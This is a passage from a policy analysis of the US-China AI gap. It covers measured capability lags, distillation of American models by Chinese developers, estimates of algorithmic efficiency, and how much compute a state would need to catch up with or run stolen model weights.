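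Beijing could narrow the gap for one developer by pooling chips, which Parrack treats as an objection to relying on the American advantage. Half of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents inside China would give a single project almost as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But this would take chips from services that hundreds of millions of people use, and many of the chips are Huawei's, which are harder to train on.

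### How many months behind

Analysts measure the capability lag by checking when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score on the same test. Most published figures cover open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, so the figures could slightly overstate China's lag.

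The shortest lags come from general-purpose indexes that combine many tests. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated one such lag from the scores of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, using Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model. Epoch AI calculated another from its own Capabilities Index.

Hacking tests show longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. Epoch AI published an estimate for cybersecurity in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* pooled about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and separated benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, gave a longer-run judgement in Interconnects' *What comes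 next with open models*. Tom's Hardware published a forecast after the November rule in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, on a general index | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight models, on a general index | 4 on average |
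| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models, on hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Huxiu, May 2026 | Chinese models in general | 6 to 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| Interconnects | Open-weight models over several years | 6 to 18 |
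| Ahmed, November 2026 | Forecast for Chinese models | Up to 9 |

Chinese models' measured lag is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, which is the best evidence that the shorter estimates of the lag are too low. Developers can train on a public test's questions, or on thousands of similar ones, and raise a model's score without improving its general ability as much. This is harder when the questions are secret. The sample is small, however, with 110 results across 17 benchmarks.

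Chinese models are also weaker on some tasks than their averages suggest. In an interview with Osmonbekov (2026) for the Fortune article *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, the software executive Ameya Kanitkar said that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well, at a fifth of the cost, in the business workflows his firm tracks. American models keep their advantage on the most complex tasks. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, pointed to a physics research benchmark on which the American companies are far ahead. A state would hardly notice the lag if it wanted a model for ordinary office work, but it would if it wanted help with the hardest scientific or military problems.

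The available Chinese models are already good enough for some dangerous uses. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, includes an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

Unreleased American models widen the lag further, since the table compares only models that outsiders can test. On Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, its best internal model in November scored about 7 points higher than the best model on sale. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points. If the two scales are comparable, the internal model adds a little over three months, which roughly doubles the lag. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the true addition is probably smaller.

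It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese models have been catching up on its hacking tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that the overall gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Tang's remark about a widening gap and AISI's result can both be right if Chinese developers are improving faster on the kinds of tasks that testers measure than on others.

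### Why a tenfold gap produces such a short lag

On any of these measures, the lag is much shorter than a tenfold difference in compute would suggest. Huxiu estimates that the Chinese compute available for training is at about the American level of mid-2023, and calculates that Chinese models would trail by more than two years if ability depended only on compute. Better algorithms explain some of the difference, because they keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so developers who reach it later need less.

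RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that export controls affect individual training runs less easily than an entire ecosystem. The chip counts support this. A Chinese developer with 37,000 H100s for three months can complete a training run on the scale of the 2026 Claudes, even if it has too few other chips to run many experiments at the same time or to serve everyone who wants to use the model. A short capability lag is therefore compatible with a severe shortage, because benchmarks compare each country's best models and leave out how many people or AI agents can use them at once.

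Chinese developers have also learned to use chips more efficiently. Large language models use attention, a mechanism that weighs each token against the others in the text, and the computation this takes rises steeply as the text gets longer. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps intermediate results in memory. DeepSeek invented a method that shrinks these stored results by 93%, and a Huxiu article reports that other Chinese developers adopted it within a year. The article estimates that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as standard scaling laws predict.

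That estimate comes from comparing how good Chinese models ought to be with how good they are, so it includes the effects of everything else behind the difference, such as copied ideas and models tuned to do well on tests. A smaller memory store helps mainly when running a model and saves much less in training. And because DeepSeek publishes its methods, American companies can use them too.

A central point in Epoch AI's analysis of how companies with less compute keep up is that an efficiency trick closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both adopt it and benefit equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. New ideas from Chinese developers therefore do little to close the gap for long. Leaders also have an advantage in finding new ideas because testing them takes compute.

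Copying in the other direction helps a follower a little more. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that companies in both countries constantly take algorithmic ideas from one another, which keeps the gap in methods small. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But Epoch AI doubts that leaks make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

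A follower's largest advantage may be that it can learn from the leader's finished models, which distillation allows.

### How distillation works

The term "distillation" has changed meaning. Lambert's February 2026 Interconnects article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, traces it to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In that paper, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible answer, which contain much more information than the right answer alone. Companies that sell access to closed models don't give customers all those probabilities, so developers now usually collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to reproduce them. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this.

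A developer first pretrains its own model. It then sends a stronger model a large set of questions and tasks, discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning that led to them, which is why American companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also describes using the stronger model to clean up a developer's existing training data and to grade the developer's model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

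This saves the follower compute in two ways. The American company's chips generate the examples, and the student begins reinforcement learning already able to solve many of the problems, so it wastes fewer attempts.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert, whom CNAS cites, estimates that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, compared with an estimated 6.4 billion in DeepSeek-R1's entire fine-tuning dataset. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, while a final training run of 10^26 operations might cost $120 million to $560 million.

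### What American agencies allege, and the replies

In their joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies reach the models through resellers that disguise who the customer is, and by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them.

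The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. They say it makes development faster and cheaper, though their summary gives no figure for either. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to its own scientific and technological efforts, as Osmonbekov reports.

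Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used several American models to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions with the same names, but several of the listed models would still be too recent for the dates they give.

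Accounts of Moonshot conflict in a similar way. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi K3 as a teacher, given the timing. Lambert was reasoning from public dates, while the agencies may have seen American companies' records of who used their models. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot collected a great deal of Fable 5 data late in K3's training and gained little from it.

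These problems weaken the claims about particular models more than the general allegation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each supported with their own reports.

### How much ability distillation transfers

DeepSeek used R1 to teach several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, and Epoch AI looked at the results. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly on a competition maths exam (AIME), a broader set of maths problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active weights are those a model uses for each token.

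| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, middle | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's ability with about a twenty-fifth of the active weights. On GPQA, a set of science questions that depend more on broad knowledge, even the largest student scores nine points below the teacher. A developer that tested only MATH would conclude that distillation had cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of hundreds, but the GPQA scores suggest a factor of several.

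Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a tenfold compute disadvantage would in effect shrink to 2.5-fold. That would explain much of Chinese models' short lag, but Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy.

Lambert thinks the effect is shrinking. Distilled answers are most useful in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples, and especially when a developer enters a new field and needs initial examples. A fine-tuning set might contain about a million questions. Developers must then do extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of a model's final ability than it used to. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so some developers may learn as much from open models as from Claude or GPT. *Distillation Aint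 What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from June, similarly argues that frontier outputs give reasoning a useful start but that losing them would not massively hamper Chinese developers.

Lambert and CNAS disagree most about grading. CNAS describes Chinese developers using American models to judge their own models' attempts during reinforcement learning, which would let distillation help at the stage that now matters most. Lambert replies that such grading is messy and that no one could afford to use a model as expensive as Fable for it. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and others used Claude in something resembling a reinforcement learning process, but Lambert says the number of samples was very small. CNAS's other argument is that experienced companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into something that didn't help. This is evidence that distillation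 helps, but it costs only a few million dollars, so it would be worth doing even for a modest gain.

The counts of exchanges don't show whether distillation is the main source of the models' ability either. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot but only 150,000 to DeepSeek, whose models are among China's most powerful. If distillation were the main source, MiniMax's models should be well ahead of DeepSeek's. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek also drew on OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models.

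A proper test would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that the experiment could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. American companies are now blocking more of the accounts that distillers use, but Washington tightened the chip rules in the same months, so a wider gap between American and Chinese models in 2027 would have at least two plausible causes.

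The evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers a meaningful amount of compute, but that it could not produce models as good as theirs without substantial training by the developers themselves. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want strong measures against distillation, but they accept that how much ability it transfers is disputed and that Chinese companies make real advances themselves.

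### Distillation compared with stolen weights

Distillation and weight theft both let a state benefit from American training compute, so each reduces the value of the other. A distiller needs accounts and a few million dollars, and CNAS notes that distillation bypasses all the security companies have paid for to protect their weights. Distillation also carries less legal risk. Sokhansanj argues that it probably isn't theft of trade secrets under current American law, because the distiller sees only answers that an ordinary customer could get, though using false identities to get them may be a crime.

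But distilling a model yields much less than stealing its weights, because the student model can be only as good as the developer's own pretraining and reinforcement learning allow, and both take chips. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar point in a memorandum on Chinese distillation. He said that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities but let foreign companies sell similar models at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

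The distiller also depends on what American companies choose to sell. It can't learn from an internal model, can't easily learn from one like Mythos that only approved customers may use, and has to repeat the work with each new release. Companies can close its accounts, and the agencies recommend that they also subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting the practice. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* disagrees and expects only a temporary setback, worst for the independent developers and milder for large companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

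Theft can also make distillation work better. Someone who holds a model's weights can read its hidden reasoning and the probability it gives to every possible token. Hinton and colleagues' original method used those probabilities. The model's developer could not limit the number of questions or alter the answers. A state with too few chips to serve a huge stolen model to many users could instead use it to teach a smaller one, as The Cipher Brief's piece suggested.

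The value of a theft therefore depends on what the rival could get without it. If a model is on open sale, a developer that can distil it has already made part of the saving that theft would bring, perhaps a several-fold one, so the weights are worth less. A developer cannot distil an unreleased model. Blocking distillation makes stealing either kind of model more valuable, because the state would lose a cheap source of American training data and have fewer ways to replace it.

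## Adjusting for better algorithms

Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to match a stolen model, so the theft saves less compute as time passes. If the requirement falls fast enough, a state short of chips can wait a while and train its own model. The stolen model keeps its value for longer if the requirement falls slowly, or falls mainly for developers that already have plenty of chips.

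### How researchers measure efficiency

With any given set of methods, more training compute produces a more capable model, so a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis shows a rising curve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as shifting this curve to the left, so that developers can reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute. The gain in algorithmic efficiency is the size of that shift at a fixed level of capability. If matching a certain model took 6 × 10^25 operations last year and takes 10^25 now, efficiency has improved sixfold. Algorithmic efficiency also includes improvements that aren't strictly algorithmic, such as cleaner training data.

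Holding ability fixed is hard because models master most benchmarks within a few years, and sometimes within months, so no single test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 benchmarks. They placed each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, choosing the values that best reproduced the scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The estimated abilities were 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.28 for o1 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

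They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of methods:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from models in three generations of Meta's Llama that differ in compute but share a training recipe, and it averages 0.168. With k set to that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

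The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is. The original Llama family implies a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. The ninefold figure may better suit a follower with few chips, which would copy the most efficient model it could find rather than the largest.

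The calculation also relies on uncertain estimates of training compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Anthropic's models were too high. If public estimates overstate compute more for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than the calculation suggests.

Older estimates are lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which measured only pretraining, found a gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years, or roughly threefold a year. The transformer, the architecture nearly all large language models now use, contributed a sevenfold gain, or nearly two years of progress. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, a May 2025 essay, guessed that overall progress was closer to 4.5-fold a year, including gains from reinforcement learning and better data, and that progress in pretraining alone had probably slowed to somewhat less than threefold.

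The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, published the highest estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper compares the first model to reach a given ability with later models that matched it using record-low compute. It estimates that the compute needed to match a given ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year from 2023 to 2025, including gains made after pretraining.

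| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | Overall ability, about 2023 to 2025 (a guess) | 4.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to match a given ability, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

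A follower cares about the catch-up rate, but MIRI's figure depends heavily on which model the count starts from. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed, as Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 did, the next efficient model makes progress look faster than it was. A catch-up rate also includes what followers learned from the leader's outputs, unless researchers exclude distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did. Sixfold is a reasonable central value, and threefold is a cautious one.

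### What the companies disclosed in late 2026

The December article in which Kaplan disclosed the size of Anthropic's training runs says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Ho and colleagues' data support a weaker claim for the period to 2025. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale. With compute held fixed, better methods would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half as much.

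The run sizes support Kaplan's statement. Training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations, while most of Anthropic's much more capable 2026 models took fewer than 10^26. But Kaplan's statement doesn't include a yearly factor, so it can't replace the sixfold estimate.

OpenAI released a different kind of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, measures pretraining progress by log-perplexity, which is the same thing as pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. A researcher takes the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, then averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Lower values are better. A fall of 0.1 means the model gives the correct token about 10% more probability on average.

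OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the results for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Loss on this text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The acceleration could have several causes other than better algorithms. OpenAI plotted the results against dates, and Raschka would have liked to see them plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from bigger runs. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the data mostly match what was already known. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of accumulated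 research, and followed it with larger runs. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI working through a backlog, and its slope is weak evidence about the next two years.

The test text is also code, so a company could lower the measure by training on more code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models.

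The data also leave out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The new data are a reason to think that the frontier is moving faster in 2026, but they give no usable value for the efficiency factor.

### How long a follower needs

The efficiency factor gives a simple estimate of how long a developer with less compute needs to match a given model. Suppose a leader trains a model today with F operations, and a follower can afford only F ÷ G, where G is the compute gap. If better methods reduce the requirement by a factor of E each year, then after t years a model of the same ability takes F ÷ E^t operations. The follower can train it once that equals what it can afford:

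F ÷ E^t = F ÷ G, so E^t = G, and t = ln(G) ÷ ln(E)

The largest American developers have about ten times the compute of the largest Chinese ones. With G = 10 and E = 6, t is 2.30 ÷ 1.79, or about 1.3 years. With E = 3, t is about 2.1 years.

Conversely, a measured lag of t years implies an effective gap of E^t, so a three-month lag at E = 6 implies a gap of only about 1.6.

| Yearly efficiency factor | Months to close a tenfold gap | Gap implied by a 3-month lag | Gap implied by a 9-month lag |
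|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 15 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 13 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 7 | 2.8 | 22 |

At sixfold, Chinese models should trail by 15 months, yet the measured lags run from about 3 months on a general index to between 8 and 10 on private benchmarks. Either Chinese developers have some other source of help, such as distillation, or the formula is too simple. It depends on these assumptions:

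- The follower's compute doesn't grow.
- The follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does. Every month of delay adds a month to the wait.
- Efficiency improves at the same rate for small training runs as for large ones, and the rate is steady.
- Training takes no time. A real follower should add about three months for the final run.
- G describes the compute that goes into the models themselves. The tenfold figure compares everything the companies have. If that gap held for research and development compute, and the follower put 23% of its share into final runs, as MiniMax did, against OpenAI's 10%, the gap between their runs would be only about fourfold. At E = 6, closing it would take ten months.
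- The follower has equally good data and staff, and learns nothing from the leader's finished models.

The assumption about growth matters most. If the follower's training runs grow by a factor of g each year, the time to close the gap becomes ln(G) ÷ (ln(E) + ln(g)). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, with E = 6, the follower closes a tenfold gap in about nine months.

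Nine months is in the middle of the range of lags on private benchmarks. With growth included, a lag of 8 to 10 months implies an 8-fold to 14-fold gap, so on those tests Chinese models are about as far behind as one would expect from their compute, without accounting for distillation. Only the shorter lags on public tests and general indexes need another explanation. But I wouldn't rely heavily on the match between lag and compute, because both the sixfold and the fourfold figures are rough.

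A state under export controls may not be able to sustain fourfold growth either. Huawei's planned output for 2026 would increase the compute inside China by about half. Chinese developers can still make their training runs grow faster than that for a few years, because a run of 10^26 operations uses only a small share of the national stock, but that share would rise with each run. If the runs grew only 1.5-fold a year, closing the gap would take nearly 13 months.

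### Why better methods also help the leader

The formula gives the time a follower needs to reach a fixed target, but the leader keeps improving in the meantime. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. Through the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. Through the performance effect, every developer, including the one with the most compute, can reach a higher level with the same spending.

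If two developers use identical methods, b is the same for both and drops out when they are compared using Ho and colleagues' equation. The remaining difference in ability is k × ln(G), which for a tenfold gap is 0.168 × 2.30, or about 0.39 units. That is roughly the distance between o1 and GPT-5. The follower stays that far behind until its share of the compute changes, however fast methods improve.

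In practice the leader's advantage may be larger. Pilz and colleagues first assumed that every developer benefits equally from new methods, but dropped this assumption because large companies attract the best researchers and have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in detail in 2019, but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Large companies have also raised their spending faster than others, which widens G.

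This changes when useful performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with ten times the compute gains nothing on that task. Followers catch up on tasks where better models are no longer more useful. Much of what a government might want from AI, such as translating documents or summarising reports, may already be close to such a ceiling, in which case the government doesn't need to steal a frontier model to do it.

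Delay reduces a model's value more in hacking and intelligence work, because opponents are improving too. Pilz and colleagues describe forms of competition in which a small relative advantage brings a large reward, such as algorithmic trading. A model that finds software flaws is worth most before defenders have used an equally good model to find and fix the same flaws. A state that gets this ability 15 months later, through better algorithms, gets something much less valuable than a state that steals it now.

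### Methods that pay off only at scale

The calculation so far assumes that everyone gets the same sixfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the benefits of important innovations depend on the size of the training run. They trained small language models, removed improvements such as newer activation functions and optimisers one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most removals raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, whereas the 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

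Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated this advantage to about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs. They attribute 88% of the gains they could explain to the transformer and to a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Developers with a lot of compute have therefore benefited more from algorithmic progress than developers with little.

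For an earlier version of the same work, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes an advantage of 6-fold at about 10^15 operations and 28-fold at about 10^17, so the benefit roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. If a new method scaled the same way at today's frontier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get less than half the leader's gain.

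That is a worst case for the follower. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the other changes they tested help about equally at every scale. Their largest model had 29 million weights, less than a thousandth of the number DeepSeek-R1 uses for each token, and nobody has published the same test at 10^25 operations. A Chinese developer training at 10^25 operations is already working at very large scale, so the gap between large Chinese and American runs is modest compared with the range over which these effects appeared.

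In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own algorithms without more chips. A state whose compute is frozen is in the same position. When a company says that its methods became several times more efficient, it has probably compared the compute used to train a new, larger model with the compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. Part of that gain exists only because the new run was larger. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, the gain is about 3.3-fold measured that way and 2.5-fold if the new methods have only last year's compute. The correction would lower E for a follower with a fixed stock of chips, but it would not come close to eliminating progress.

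Experiments with public methods show slower progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and combined them in different ways to train small models, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the six years and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient, a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

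The 1.9-fold figure is a rough floor on what a developer can gain from the open literature alone, and it excludes reinforcement learning. Patel and Han warn that the 3.7-fold figure doesn't capture the full value of work on model design, since much of that work went into making very large training runs possible without breakdowns. Those methods are of little use to someone who can't do a large run.

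Scale also matters for finding new methods. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls it a crux whether the benefits of the most important advances appear only with a large amount of compute. If they do, a researcher who tests ideas on small models will discard some of the best ones. Testing an idea at a tenth of the scale of a 10^26 run would take about 3,700 H100s for 90 days, so ten such tests would use as much compute as the final run. A company with 1.2 million H100-equivalents can run many of these tests, while one with 300,000 can run far fewer after serving its customers.

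Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat algorithmic progress as a product of spending on compute. Kaplan, who gives algorithms most of the credit for recent gains, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. This faster progress would favour whoever has the chips to run the most AI researchers. It would also raise E, but how much of the increase reached a follower would depend on how well the leaders kept their methods secret.

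### Leaks, rediscovery and the DeepSeek dispute

A follower may benefit from better algorithms because methods are hard to keep secret. Pilz and colleagues note that even methods that don't leak or leave with departing staff can be rediscovered independently. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier. That would mean the cost fell a little over threefold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper.

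DeepSeek is the usual example. Its V3 model of December 2024 and R1 model of January 2025 came close to the best American models on many tests, and the company's published training cost of $5.6 million persuaded many people that export controls had failed, or that clever engineering had made large amounts of compute unnecessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an essay that January that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he argued for stronger export controls in the same essay.

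The efficiency estimates can be used to check that reply. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost a little over five times as much as V3. Anthropic first released Sonnet in June 2024, six months before V3, and if efficiency improves sixfold a year, six months of progress accounts for a factor of 2.4. Sonnet must have finished training some time before its release, so progress accounts for more than that. Ordinary progress therefore explains a good part of V3's low cost, and DeepSeek's own skill, cheaper chip time or distilled data could explain the rest.

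R1's low compute is harder to explain this way. R1 used an estimated tenth of o1's compute but appeared only four months later, and algorithmic progress of sixfold a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of less than two in that time. Either DeepSeek found a way to train the same kind of model with much less compute, or the estimate for o1, which is speculative, is too high.

DeepSeek showed that a developer with limited compute can quickly match a leader's new kind of model, and by publishing its methods it gave other followers the same chance. But the overall lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, so DeepSeek did not show that such a developer can keep up.

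There is also some evidence that the leaders keep methods to themselves. If Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its peers, some of its methods haven't spread even to American companies with plenty of money, staff and chips. A Chinese developer might then face a delay in learning such methods on top of the compute gap, and at E = 6 a full year's delay would be equivalent to having one-sixth as much compute.

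Better algorithms raise the value of the training methods as well as the weights. Stolen weights give a state one model, which becomes outdated. Stolen methods would make every later training run more efficient, for as long as the leaders' methods remained secret and useful. A state with enough chips to train models would gain more from the methods, but one with too few to train at all would still gain more from the weights.

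### When efficiency weakens the argument

At 35% utilisation, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations requires about 37,000 H100s for 90 days. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a follower that learns all the new methods needs about 6,200 after one year and 1,000 after two. If it improves threefold a year, the follower needs about 12,300 after one year and 4,100 after two. The compute that a theft saves halves every five to eight months, so stealing weights a year after a model's release saves little compute beyond what a patient state could save by waiting.

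Waiting for better algorithms works for a state that wants a particular level of ability and doesn't mind getting it late. It also works better for a state that already has large training runs under way and can therefore use the methods that need scale.

Better algorithms don't help a state that wants to be at the frontier, because the frontier will have moved by the time the state gets there. Theft gains such a state the whole interval between the leader's model and its own. Under the formula, that interval is between nine months and a little over two years for a tenfold gap, depending on how fast the state's compute grows and on the efficiency factor. The interval is longer for an unreleased model, because outsiders haven't been able to study how it behaves.

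Tighter export controls also lengthen the interval. With E = 6, a follower whose training runs grow fourfold a year closes a tenfold gap in about nine months, while one whose runs stop growing needs more than 15 months. Controls that keep a follower's training runs from growing therefore add about half a year to the head start that stolen weights would give it, if it has the chips to run them.

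## Checking what a state short of chips could run

The number of chips needed to run stolen weights depends mostly on the use. A hacking unit could run a stolen frontier model on about a hundred Huawei chips, while serving the model to a large population could take a third of the computing power inside China.

### Chips for one copy

A model reads weights from memory for every token it produces, so the weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. American developers keep the size of their models secret, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (2026). A hypothetical frontier model might have 5 trillion. At one byte each, they take up 5 terabytes, and on chips with 128 gigabytes of memory:

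5,000 GB ÷ 128 GB = 39.1, or 40 chips

The table repeats this calculation for four chips that Chinese companies own or are beginning to receive. The Ascend figures come from Huawei, as reported by Tom's Hardware, and the rest come from Nvidia.

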